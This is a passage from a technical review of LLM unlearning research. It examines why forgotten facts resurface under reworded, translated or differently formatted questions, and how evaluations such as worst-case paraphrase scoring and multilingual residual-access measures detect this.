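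In one example, the question was which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. NPO reduced the probability of the dataset's answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still gave the correct answer in a shorter sentence: "She mainly writes in English."

In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) reworded both the questions and the answers in one test, which helps to separate the two effects. They made Llama-2-7B forget two TOFU authors, then measured the average probability of paraphrased answers to the original questions and to reworded ones. For DPO, it was 17.5% with the original questions and 17.9% with the reworded ones. For task-vector subtraction, it was 13.5% and 14.7%. Among the methods for which they report both figures, rewording the question added at most about one percentage point, so a paraphrased answer was about as likely with the question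 used in unlearning as with a reworded one.

These percentages are weaker evidence that the knowledge survived. They are probably adjusted for length, as the paper's other probabilities are, so they describe a typical token rather than the whole sentence. In a related test, a model that had never seen the two authors gave the correct answers a probability of 15.5%. Much of the probability of a paraphrased answer may come from ordinary words that any fluent model could predict.

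### Forgetting that depends on the task format

A reworded question may bring the answer back because the model has learned to forget in only one kind of task. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) call this *form-dependent bias* in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*. They tested for it in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using facts about 200 famous people that the models had learned in pretraining. They asked for the facts in four formats: a plain question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a question that the model had to answer one character at a time.

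The last two formats test whether unlearning has suppressed the fact or only certain tokens. If historical fiction is option B in a question about Carmen, the model only has to write "B", and no unlearning step made "B" less likely. When the model spells out an answer, it uses tokens for single characters, which also differ from the tokens used in unlearning.

The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the probability of the correct answer in Llama-3-8B. The first number in each cell is for people the model was meant to forget, and the second is for people it was meant to remember.

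| Method | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 42, 8 | 49, 21 | 20, 8 | 15, 4 |
| NPO | 47, 6 | 53, 21 | 20, 7 | 17, 5 |
| Refusal training | 58, 48 | 34, 29 | 6, 5 | 19, 14 |
| DPO | 49, 33 | 27, 20 | 4, 1 | 12, 6 |

Refusal training mostly taught the model to refuse plain questions, whoever they were about, and this habit didn't extend to multiple choice. Its effect fell from 58% on plain questions to 6% on multiple choice, but on plain questions it also cut the probability for retained people by 48%. Although the drop appears to be the clearest sign of the bias, there was little selective forgetting that could have carried over to multiple choice.

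GA and NPO are better evidence for the explanation. In every format, they suppressed the correct answer more for the people to be forgotten than for the others, but they suppressed it much less when the model had to answer with a letter or spell the answer out. So they suppressed the fact somewhat, and the particular tokens much more.

The multiple-choice figures make the contrast look slightly larger than it is. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B gave the correct option a probability of 71.5%. If there were four options, complete forgetting would lower that to 25%, a reduction of only 65%. GA's 20% reduction is then about a third of the maximum possible, which is still less than its reduction on plain questions.

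In Mistral-7B, by contrast, GA lowered the multiple-choice probability by only 3% and the spelled-out probability by 55%. The spelled-out probability also fell by 42% for retained people, so the 55% drop apparently happened partly because the model had lost some of its general ability to spell out answers.

Ye and colleagues attribute these patterns to the format of the training samples. Their experiment can't fully establish this, because the methods differed in loss as well as format. Refusal training and DPO used questions and answers, while GA and NPO used running text. Testing one method on the same facts in each format would isolate the effect of format.

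### Suppressed templates and surviving names

Even within one format, unlearning may suppress the wrong words. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied TOFU questions that give an author's place and date of birth and ask for the full name. One answer starts with "The full name of the fictitious author", repeats the birth details, and ends with "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". Everything except the name is a template that many answers share.

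They compared the model's average loss on the two kinds of words while it was unlearning ten authors:

$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{name}}}.$$

The ratio rose steadily, so unlearning was suppressing the template more than the name. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to repetition in both the questions and the answers. If ten questions share a template, one pass through them suppresses the shared phrases ten times but each name only once.

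One experiment tested the cause directly by keeping the question the same and writing the start of the answer for the model, stopping just before the name. The model completed this opening with the exact full name in about 90% of cases, and throughout unlearning it revealed names more often with the opening than without it. The opening shouldn't have helped if unlearning had removed the name. The 90% figure is based on about ten names, but the effect is large.

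They then reworded the questions in the forget set to break their shared pattern, and repeated the unlearning. The loss ratio settled near 1. When they supplied the opening again, the model gave the name in 30% of cases after 25 steps and never in later tests. The reworded questions covered the same facts, and many of the answers in the examples they show still follow the template. Varying the questions alone seems to have been enough to direct the unlearning at the names.

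Yoon and colleagues report another result that fits this explanation, although they report it for a different purpose. After unlearning with the original forget set, the model's ROUGE score was 0.84 on world facts but only 0.10 on the invented authors it was meant to remember. Answers about those authors use the same templates as the forgotten answers, so a model that had lost the templates would fail on them but still answer ordinary questions. Brief training on questions of the same form about other authors also brought the forgotten names back, presumably because it repaired the template.

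This could explain why a reworded question succeeds. If someone asks which writer was born in Kuwait City on that date, the model may begin its reply differently and give the name without using the damaged template. But the experimenters kept the original question and supplied the original opening of the reply. Their experiment shows that the names survived, and the explanation for reworded questions is an inference from that result.

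TOFU may also be an extreme case, because many of its questions and answers are very similar. Newspaper articles and novels repeat fewer sentence patterns, so unlearning updates have less of a template to act on.

### Lost focus on words in the question

The templates in that experiment belong mainly to the answer. Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked at the question and asked which of its words the model was using. Their method, UNPACT, deletes one token at a time and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. For a question $x$, a token $x_i$ in it and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the token's contribution is

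$$C(x_i,y)=LP(x,y)-LP(x\setminus\{x_i\},y),\qquad LP(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log p(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}).$$

A positive value means the token supported the answer. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the question's *key tokens*. The model's focus counts as preserved if the key tokens before and after unlearning overlap enough.

One question in the news data is about the pay rise that nurses and other health staff in NHS Scotland accepted from April 2023. The original model answered 6.5% and relied on tokens such as "rise" and "Scotland". The unlearned model answered 7% and no longer relied on those tokens. In another case, the unlearned model still gave the correct amount of data stolen by a group of hackers, and "data" was still a key token.

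Zhang and colleagues tested six methods on three models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, using news, the Harry Potter novels, and the biosecurity part of WMDP. The table gives the share of questions on which the model kept its focus, averaged over the six methods.

| Data | When the model still answered correctly | When it no longer did |
|---|---|---|
| News | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| Harry Potter | 49.6% | 28.2% |
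| WMDP biosecurity | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The difference is in the same direction for every method and dataset, but its size varies a lot. On news data, it was 57 percentage points for NPO with ordinary training on the retain set and only 10 for RMU. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the prompt, so that it emphasized the original key tokens, the models recovered a good part of the lost answers.

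The comparison doesn't show that the models forgot because they lost focus on the key words. UNPACT measures how much each word contributes to whatever answer the model gives. On forgotten questions, it compares the words that supported one answer, such as 6.5%, with the words that supported a different one, such as 7%. Those words could differ simply because the answers do, whatever caused the change. Focus also doesn't seem to be necessary for a correct answer. On WMDP, the models had lost it on about three quarters of the questions they still answered correctly, although Zhang and colleagues point out that key words matter less there because the answer options are fixed.

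The recovery result is a stronger reason to take the explanation seriously because it comes from changing the input, not just from comparing cases. It shows that much of the knowledge was still in the model and that a change in wording could bring it out. Emphasizing a keyword could work by restoring the model's focus, but it could also work by changing how the answer begins.

### Correct answers in the inner layers

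Knowledge that survives unlearning might be visible inside the model before the last layers produce an answer. Wang, Jing and colleagues looked for it as part of their benchmark, UGBench, which covers 13 unlearning methods. Nine of these are GA, DPO and NPO, each alone and with either of two retain terms. The others include task-vector subtraction and a method that only adds an instruction to the prompt. UGBench tests the methods on TOFU, Harry Potter questions and a collection of simple facts. Besides reworded questions, it includes questions that replace names with aliases, reverse relations or ask for facts that follow from the forgotten one.

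Researchers read off the next-token probabilities at every layer of a model unlearned with gradient ascent (GA) and checked where the first key token of the correct answer ranked. Its rank rose quickly in the middle layers and stayed high in the final ones. They concluded that unlearned models still recall the facts in their middle layers, and that this is one reason forgetting fails to carry over to reworded questions.

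But the correct token was also near the top at the end, so it wasn't hidden. The results for ten TOFU authors suggest that many of the models had hardly forgotten anything. This table shows the average probability of the correct answer in Llama-2-7B.

| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference model | 14.6% | 12.3% |
| Instruction in the prompt only | 90.2% | 64.2% |
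| GA | 83.4% | 60.2% |
| NPO | 84.4% | 61.5% |
| Task-vector subtraction | 78.7% | 59.8% |

Rewording lowered the probability of the correct answer for every model in the table. GA's 60.2% on reworded questions is far above the reference model's 12.3% because GA had barely reduced the probability under either wording, so the answer had not disappeared and come back. Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates to keep utility similar across methods, which may explain why the unlearning was so mild. A model that still outputs the correct answer would naturally also contain it in its middle layers.

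Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, offer better evidence because they examined models that no longer gave the answer. They trained a small decoder, called a *probe*, on part of the forget set to produce answers directly from the activations at a given layer, then tested it on the rest. One news question was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. A Llama-2-7B model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, and one unlearned with SimNPO answered 2000. The probe produced 2005 from layer 28 of each model, close to the end of the network.

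Substantial leakage of this kind has been reported on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, including with RMU, which had looked safe in earlier tests. Those tests used simpler probes that only had to choose between multiple-choice options, and RMU can disrupt that choice without removing the information needed to write out an answer.

They also proved that a fact can be present in a model's activations and invisible in its output. The last layer computes the logits as $WR+b$, where $R$ is the vector of activations it receives. Suppose that moving $R$ along some direction $v$ adds the same amount to every logit. The softmax function depends only on differences between logits, so the output doesn't change. If the additions differ from a common value by at most $\varepsilon$, then under some assumptions about the noise

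$$I(S;Z\mid C)\leq\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),\qquad I(S;R)\geq\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right).$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity carries about another. $S$ is the fact, $Z$ is the next token in the output, and $C$ is the text so far. $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for each possible value of the fact, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out those positions are, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise. If $\mu_S$ is normally distributed with variance 3, $\tau^2=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the activations contain at least one bit of information about the fact, enough to settle a yes-or-no question, while the output contains less than a thousandth of a bit.

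The theorem shows that such hiding is possible, but it doesn't show that NPO or RMU causes it. It concerns the activations that enter the last step, whereas the example used layer 28, and later layers could still have removed the information. A probe also shows only what an extra trained component can extract, which may be more than a user could get by rewording a question. Reisizadeh and colleagues give good evidence that the answer can survive unlearning, but not good evidence of which wordings would bring it out.

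### Does it matter how the model learned the fact?

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that a fact is easier to remove when the model learned it from several wordings, although one might expect it to be harder because there are more ways to reach it. They fine-tuned three models on facts about invented people. Some versions learned each fact from a single sentence and others from several paraphrases. They then unlearned some of the facts with GA or task-vector subtraction, using the original training sentences, one new wording or several new wordings as the forget set.

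They tested the models with wordings used in neither training nor unlearning, and measured how well each model forgot the targets while keeping the other facts. Models that had learned from several wordings did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons, and in 39 of 48 when the test used the original training sentences.

Learning from several wordings has a real but often small advantage. The models that learned this way also knew the facts better before unlearning. On unseen wordings, Llama-2-7B gave the answers an average probability of 0.68 after learning from several wordings, against 0.47 after learning from one sentence. Half of the 48 comparisons use a score that doesn't correct for this difference. The other half use a corrected score, where 0.5 means that the model lost the target facts and the other facts at the same rate. On the corrected score, learning from several wordings did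 at least as well in about four fifths of the comparisons, though its lead was sometimes as small as 0.63 to 0.62.

This may be because a model trained on only one wording of a fact partly memorizes the wording itself, whereas a model trained on several has to learn what they have in common. Making any one wording less likely would then affect the shared part. Wu and colleagues didn't look inside the models, so this is a guess, but it fits the evidence on templates, where unlearning was more thorough when the sentence pattern varied.

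The experiment also found that unlearning was hardly selective when the models had learned the facts from short biographies that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. Most corrected scores in this case were close to 0.5. Unlearning worked better when the request covered everything about a person. Giving each fact its own sentence within the biography also helped, raising the scores by 0.09 to 0.14.

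In real pretraining data, a well-known fact appears in many wordings, which should make it easier to unlearn, but mostly in passages full of other facts, which should make it harder. The models in this experiment learned everything by fine-tuning, so the results don't show which effect is stronger for pretrained knowledge.

### Where the explanations agree and where they compete

According to all of these explanations, unlearning makes the model less likely to follow certain words with certain others, but the fact survives. Several of the explanations may apply to the same case. For example, NPO made the model unlikely to start its answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa with her name, so it started with "She" instead and still answered "English". The usual opening became less likely, as the template explanation predicts, and an already likely alternative became more likely, as squeezing predicts.

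Explanations differ on whether unlearning suppresses the key words at all. Ye and colleagues found that GA halved the probability of the missing words in a sentence with a blank. Yoon and colleagues ran a similar test, supplying the opening of the answer so that the model only had to produce the name, and the names came back almost every time. The most likely reason for the difference is the forget set. TOFU's name questions share a single template, so unlearning can suppress the template instead of the names, whereas running text about famous people has no such template. When Yoon and colleagues varied the TOFU questions, supplying the opening no longer brought the names back.

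The lost-focus explanation is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that answers survive inside the model. A model that didn't use the important words in a question shouldn't be able to retrieve the answer, yet the probe found 2005 in the activations of a model that had received the original question. On that evidence, the model processes the question correctly and a late layer changes the output. UNPACT would still register this as lost focus, because it measures only the output. The two papers used similar methods and news data but different runs, so the conflict is unresolved.

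Only some of this evidence bears on causes. Ye and colleagues proved that format matters by changing the task format, but this doesn't explain why it matters. The layer rankings in UGBench and the comparison of key tokens are correlations. The squeezing effect follows mathematically from softmax, and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* partially tests it. When the loss also penalized the model's most likely alternatives, their probability stopped rising.

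The clearest causal evidence comes from experiments that changed the text but kept the facts the same. Yoon and colleagues supplied the start of an answer or varied the questions in the forget set, and Wu and colleagues varied the sentences from which the model learned. The results of all three changes suggest that uniform wording is a cause of fragile forgetting. How much varied wording helps is less certain. When Wu and colleagues used several new wordings in the forget set instead of one, GA's corrected score improved by at most 0.04. That gain is much smaller than the complete suppression that Yoon and colleagues saw on TOFU's names.

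## How is failure on reworded questions measured, and how common is it?

A test that only repeats the wording used in unlearning can make a method look better than it is. Asking for the same fact in other words is a fairer test, provided the new question has the same answer and doesn't give it away. The score is also hard to interpret unless we know how well the model answered the same question before unlearning.

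### Writing the new questions

In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) tested a new unlearning method on a reworded version of TOFU. They had a GPT model write one paraphrase for each of 1,017 questions about forgotten authors, retained authors, real authors and world facts. They told the model to keep the exact meaning and correct answer but use substantially different words and a different sentence structure. The paraphrase could not copy more than three words in a row, add or remove information, turn a "who" question into a "when" question, or swap a concept such as genre for a related one such as profession.

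Choi and colleagues then checked the results automatically. Overlap with the original wording was moderate, with an average ROUGE-L score of 0.50 out of 1. For meaning, they used a small model that turns each question into a vector, and compared the vectors $u$ and $v$ of the two versions by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The average was 0.93, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. For example, "Where would you find the Eiffel Tower?" became "In which location is the Eiffel Tower situated?"

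A paraphrase can get a high similarity score despite a small change that matters. One paraphrase asks how the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa classifies "herself" regarding gender, which reveals the answer and breaks the rule against adding information. Another changes the birth date 05/11/1991 to May 11, 1991. That date is wrong if TOFU always puts the day first, as it does in another question, where 08/09/1956 means the 8th of September. Such errors can make a model appear to remember more or less than it does.

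Testing a model on reworded questions before unlearning helps to show which failures unlearning didn't cause. With two of TOFU's invented authors in the forget set, the original model answered 82.5% of the forget-set questions correctly in their original wording, but only 50.0% when Choi and colleagues reworded them. On the retained authors, who are also invented, its score fell from 90.0% to 56.8%. On real authors it fell only from 81.4% to 77.0%, and on world facts it hardly changed. Bad paraphrases should have lowered the scores of all four groups, so it is more likely that the model had learned each fact about the invented authors from a single wording. A low score on reworded TOFU questions therefore partly reflects how the model learned the facts, rather than the effect of unlearning.

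### Scoring the answers

The scoring method determines which kind of leakage evaluators can find. One method computes the probability of the stored answer after the reworded question, which takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate a reply. This detects a model that still gives the stored answer in its original wording, but it misses the same fact in a new sentence. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the stored answer, gives a reworded reply partial credit at best. Only an LLM judge, which checks the reply for the fact itself, can be expected to recognize a reworded answer to a reworded question.

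Choi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge the answers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the percentage of forget-set questions the model answered correctly. BLUR and PDU are existing methods that use different optimization schemes to balance forgetting and utility, and SAUL is Choi and colleagues' own method.

| Model | Two authors, original wording | Two authors, reworded | Twenty authors, original wording | Twenty authors, reworded |
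|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 82.5 | 50.0 | 84.5 | 67.0 |
| BLUR | 36.0 | 49.0 | 28.8 | 27.0 |
| PDU | 8.3 | 36.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| SAUL | 1 or less | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

With two authors to forget, PDU removed about 90% of the correct answers under the original wording but only about a quarter when the questions were reworded. BLUR removed more than half under the original wording and almost none under the new one. With 20 authors, rewording made little difference to either method. There is no steady trend with the size of the forget set, because with ten authors both models answered about 60% of the reworded questions, nearly as many as before unlearning. The settings of a particular run may matter as much as the method.

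Every other method in the comparison with usable results produced a model that answered fewer than 5% of the reworded questions. These low rates are weak evidence of successful unlearning, because a badly damaged model will fail on almost any wording. Choi and colleagues had tuned most of these methods until the forget-set ROUGE score was around 0.03, far below what a retrained reference model could be expected to score. When asked for the name of an author born in Kuwait City, one of these models began with a wrong first name and then repeated the word "experience".

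The damage also appears smaller when the questions are reworded. For retained authors, SAUL lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 68.3% on the original questions, but only from 56.8% to 52.3% on the reworded ones. Much of what the model lost may have been its memory of particular phrases.

### One wording or many

A single paraphrase can miss a fact that another would bring out, so some evaluators ask each question in many ways. They then have to combine the results. Let $I_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly in wording $j$, and 0 if it does not. With $N$ questions and $m$ wordings of each, the average and worst-case scores are

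$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}I_{ij},\qquad \text{worst case}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}I_{ij}.$$

The worst-case score counts a fact as remembered if any wording draws it out. Suppose the forget set has four facts about Carmen Montenegro, and an evaluator asks for each in five wordings. Here are the numbers of correct replies from two imaginary models:

| Model | Genre | Birthplace | First novel | Prize | Average | Worst case |
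|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 100% |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 20% | 25% |

The averages are equal, but a persistent user could get all four facts from model A and only one from model B.

*Unlearning That Lasts* recommends worst-case scoring for the forget set and averages for the retain set. Worst-case scoring suits the forget set because someone who wants a forgotten fact can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, and a person who has asked for erasure would not be satisfied if the fact were only hard to reach. A user who wants ordinary information will usually ask once, so an average is more suitable for the retain set. If the four facts about Carmen were in the retain set, the worst-case formula would give model A a perfect score, although it fails four times out of five. *Learning What to Forget* has since adopted a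 similar evaluation, with paraphrases, an LLM judge and worst-case scoring.

Worst-case scores can only rise as an evaluator adds wordings, so results from a paper that uses 5 paraphrases aren't comparable with results from one that uses 15. Extra attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. If each of 18 attempts had an independent 5% chance of success, the model would get the question right at least once with probability $1-0.95^{18}$, or about 60%. On a yes-or-no question, it would almost certainly do so. To limit this problem, *Unlearning That Lasts* introduces a dataset of open questions about little-known details of five historical events, such as how many seconds into its flight the space shuttle Challenger broke apart.

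Luck and the choice of wording also raise the original model's score. Before any unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on those history questions rose by about 31 percentage points, from about 45% with one wording to 76% in the worst case over 15 paraphrases. Each paraphrase was asked both alone and after three solved questions from the retain set. The largest rise for an unlearned model was 43 points, with RMU, so most of a rise that size could have happened without any unlearning.

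*Unlearning That Lasts* also gives the original model's scores on RWKU, the benchmark of real-world knowledge, so the same comparison is possible. The models had to forget ten famous people, and the evaluators used nine paraphrases. The last two columns show each score divided by the original model's score under the same scoring method.

| Method | One wording | Worst case | Share left, one wording | Share left, worst case |
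|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.1% | 78.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GA, mild setting | 40.5% | 68.7% | 66% | 87% |
| GradDiff | 0.0% | 22.1% | 0% | 28% |
| DPO | 28.2% | 42.0% | 46% | 53% |
| NPO | 24.4% | 50.4% | 40% | 64% |

Testing only one wording clearly overstated forgetting for GradDiff and NPO, but much less so for DPO. On fill-in-the-blank questions about the same people, worst-case scores were also at least 16 points higher than single-wording scores for every method. But the share of knowledge left after unlearning was almost the same under both kinds of scoring for NPO (58% and 61%) and DPO (55% and 53%). In those cases, the unlearned model scored higher under worst-case scoring because any model does.

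Rewording doesn't account for all of the rise, either. For GradDiff, paraphrases alone brought back 11.5% of the answers to ordinary questions, and paraphrases placed after solved questions brought back 12.4%. The two kinds of prompt together brought back 22.1%, so they recovered mostly different facts.

Adding more kinds of question doesn't always reveal more knowledge that the model has kept. On the history dataset, the evaluators added fill-in-the-blank versions and hints to a test that already had 15 paraphrases. The worst-case score rose from 3% to 4% for NPO and stayed the same for the other five methods. GradDiff scored 0% in every format.

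### A test in 174 languages

Translating a question keeps its meaning but changes almost all of its words. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into 174 combinations of language and script. They fine-tuned three small models, from the Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, on TOFU's invented authors, using one of 27 languages each time. For each model and language, they also trained a reference model on data that left out 20 of these authors. They then applied SimNPO, GradDiff and RMU separately to each fine-tuned model to unlearn those 20 authors in the same language, which produced 243 unlearned models.

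Raw probabilities would be hard to compare across so many languages. A model may know little Somali, or a translation may be clumsy. Skow and colleagues therefore measured what they call *residual access*:

$$R=\frac{p_U-p_O}{p_{FT}-p_O}.$$

Each $p$ is the probability a model gives the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length and averaged over the questions. $p_{FT}$ is for the fine-tuned model before unlearning, $p_U$ is for the unlearned model, and $p_O$ is for the reference model. $R$ is 1 if unlearning changed nothing and 0 if the unlearned model matches the reference. The share removed is $1-R$, which exceeds 100% if the model has over-unlearned. The formula partly corrects for clumsy translations because they affect all three models.

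Suppose that in the language used for unlearning, the fine-tuned model gives the answers a probability of 0.90, the reference model 0.10 and the unlearned model 0.14. Then $R=0.04/0.80=0.05$, so unlearning has removed 95% of the probability that fine-tuning added. In another language the probabilities might be 0.30, 0.10 and 0.17, which gives $R=0.07/0.20=0.35$, so unlearning has removed only 65%. The excess over the reference model is still small, at 0.07 compared with 0.04. Fine-tuning in one language adds much less knowledge in the others, so even a small excess can be a large percentage of what was added.

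Skow and colleagues also controlled for how much each method had unlearned. They saved the model at short intervals during unlearning and chose the first version that reached at least 95% removal in the language used for unlearning, then tested that version in the other languages. Without this rule, a method that had reduced the model to producing gibberish would seem to forget well in every language, and one that had barely begun would seem to protect the retained facts. The methods still aren't matched exactly, because a method can overshoot the threshold between two saved versions.

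| Measure | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in the trained language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removal with the question translated | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal with question and answer translated | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

RMU appeared to work perfectly in the trained language, but more than a third of the access to the knowledge remained when both the question and the answer were in another language. RMU was most often weakest in Russian, in 27 of the 70 models that Skow and colleagues compared on this point. SimNPO's weaknesses varied much more between models. GradDiff's average of 110.5% is misleading because it combines languages in which the model fell below the reference with others in which knowledge remained.

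Translating only the question and leaving the answer in the trained language had much less effect. All three methods still removed more than 90% of the access. This fits the earlier evidence that a paraphrased answer can survive even when the question is unchanged, although translation is a much larger change than a paraphrase. The last three rows of the table cover only languages in which the fine-tuned model had learned a measurable amount. When the question and answer were in the same language, about half of the alternative languages met that condition.

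### Two scripts for one language

Changing only the form of the question can greatly affect how much forgetting is measured. Skow and colleagues used Hindi in its native script and in Latin letters to vary the writing without changing the language. In one case, they unlearned which genre an invented author, Kalkidan Abera, mainly writes in, using questions in Latin letters and answers in the native script. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when they asked the question in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when they asked it in the native script.

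The pattern held on average across 318 facts, with two model families and with unlearning in either script. The score was the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, which rises as the model forgets. SimNPO raised the score by 6.05 more when the test used the same script as the unlearning than when it used the other script, which means the answer's probability fell by an extra factor of about 420. With RMU, the difference was 8.26, or a factor of about 3,900.

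These figures are hard to reconcile with the 91% removal after translating the question into other languages. One possible reason is that the models learned to react to the script. Yao and colleagues had warned of a similar effect when the forget set and the retain set have different formats. The Hindi runs also all used exactly 100 updates instead of stopping at a matched level of forgetting, so the size of the effect is harder to compare with the other results. But an answer that keeps a probability of 0.955 has clearly not been forgotten.

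### Which English rewordings work best?

Skow and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to rewrite the English questions according to an existing list of 25 paraphrase types. One type, called identity, leaves the question unchanged as a control. The other 24 reword it, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, changing the order of phrases, or turning an active sentence into a passive one. Not every type works for every question, so 4,000 questions yielded 52,916 paraphrases, about 13 each.

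The ranking orders the types of rewording by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer after each one. For every question that two types shared, the type with the higher probability won. A type's win rate is the share of shared questions it won against each other type, averaged over those types, so 50% is neutral. Only nine types shared enough questions to be ranked. SimNPO was the only unlearning method included.

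| Type of rewording | Win rate before unlearning | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Different modal verb | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Main and subordinate clauses rearranged | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Question turned into a request, or similar | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Usual synonym | 52.1% | 47.4% |
| Synonym that fits the context | 53.0% | 45.7% |
| Information spread differently over clauses | 37.3% | 44.2% |
| One word replaced by several, or the reverse | 45.3% | 43.4% |
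| Active and passive exchanged | 38.8% | 43.0% |
| Different order | 37.6% | 41.7% |

Questions reworded with a different modal verb (a word such as "can" or "would") ranked first after unlearning in all three model families. They had also ranked first before unlearning, by a wider margin, so these questions may simply be easier for the model, and the result doesn't establish that they are the best way around SimNPO. The ranking is also relative, so a question type could win every comparison with a probability of 0.02 against 0.01, even though users would almost never see the fact.

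The changes in win rate are more informative about unlearning. All five types that rearrange the sentence gained 4 to 7 points, while the three that replace words fell, as did modal verbs. Unlearning seems to have worked a little less well on questions with an unfamiliar structure than on questions with unfamiliar words. This would fit the finding by Yoon and colleagues that unlearning is tied to sentence templates. But the evidence is thin, because some pairs of types shared only 12 questions. Win rates must also average 50%, so a fall for modal verbs forces the others to rise on average.

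Skow and colleagues also report the probability of the right answer to two versions of one question after unlearning. The probability was 0.827 when the question was "Tell me the full name of the author born in Baku" followed by a birth date. It was 0.621 when the question began with "What is" and gave the date before the city. The wording made a difference, but unlearning had not removed the name in either case.

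### Choosing the languages to unlearn

If forgetting carries over better between some languages than others, a developer could unlearn in the languages from which it carries over best. Skow and colleagues trained models on TOFU in six languages and unlearned with SimNPO in only three. When the six were English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, the worst choice of three left about twice as much access to the unlearned information in the other languages as the best choice did.

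Their selection method, COVER, looks at how similarly the model represents the same question in two languages. For a question in language $s$ and its translation into $t$, it takes the similarity of their activations and subtracts the similarity to the closest *different* question in $t$. The average of this difference over many harmless questions is $M_{s\to t}$. A simple version of the method then picks the set $S$ of source languages with the highest average coverage of the remaining languages $T$:

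$$F(S)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max_{s\in S}M_{s\to t}.$$

A language counts as covered if at least one source language is close to it. The full method also uses the results of earlier unlearning runs, but for Aya and Qwen it selected the same languages as the simple version.

On new forget sets from TOFU, COVER lowered residual access in the other languages by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with the average of all possible language choices. The largest reduction was from 39.2 to 28.5, on a scale where 100 means no forgetting. In the weakest case, Llama on one forget set, reusing the languages that had worked best before would have been better than using COVER. On real news articles with human translations, the reduction was only 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen when the test began at the start of an article, and it was even smaller when the test began in the middle.

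For one set of six languages, Skow and colleagues also had the models write out their answers. After unlearning in three languages chosen by COVER, a judge still found the complete forgotten answer in about 25% of replies across all six languages, and at least part of it in about half, though some of the partial answers could be lucky guesses. Randomly chosen sets of three gave 27% to 29% complete answers, and the three languages that had worked best on their own gave 25% to 32%, depending on the model.

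### Where rewording ends

In all these tests, anyone who knows the language can see that the two versions of a question are equivalent. Other tests require additional knowledge. If a question replaces an author's name with a pen name, answering it also requires knowing who used that pen name. Answering a question about the country where a certain novel's author was born requires connecting two facts, who wrote the novel and where that person was born. A model can fail such questions because it lacks the additional knowledge, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence of forgetting.

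The boundary isn't always clear. Wang, Jing and colleagues test aliases separately from rewordings in their benchmark UGBench, whereas the list of 25 paraphrase types includes both using another expression for the same person and stating the same information by inference. Neither of these is among the nine types in the ranking.

A correct answer can be ambiguous too, because the model may have inferred it from related facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness* (2025), a different paper from the probing study with the same main title, finds that such inference can make unlearning much less effective, even when the model holds the related facts with low confidence. Suppose a model no longer recalls Carmen's genre but knows that all her novels are set in ancient Rome. It could work out the answer, and so could a retrained reference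 model that had kept the same facts. Judged against the reference model, this isn't a failure to unlearn, but it is a problem for someone who wanted the fact to be unavailable.

Conversation is another step beyond rewording, since earlier turns can influence the reply. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, unlearned the biosecurity part of WMDP and then gave the models a second chance to answer each question. In one version, the second turn gave no information about whether the first answer was right:

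| Model | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B before unlearning | 66.9% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, GA | 25.0% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 24.9% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, GA | 24.9% | 28.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 24.7% | 25.1% |

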